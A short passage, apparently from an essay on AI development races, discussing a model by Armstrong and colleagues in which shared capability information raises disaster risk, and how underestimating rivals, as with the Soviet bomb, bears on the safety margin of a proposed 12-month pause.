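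Armstrong and colleagues find that better information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams at an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if both teams know both capabilities. Teams that discover they are close cut their precautions. If a middle power really is far behind, more openness should instead lower the risk by reassuring the leaders.

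Governments have also underestimated rivals. American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb about four years later than it came, an error much larger than the six-month margin in the lag test. With a two-year margin, a 12-month pause would require the outsider to be more than 30 months behind, even if it advanced at only half the frontier's old pace.
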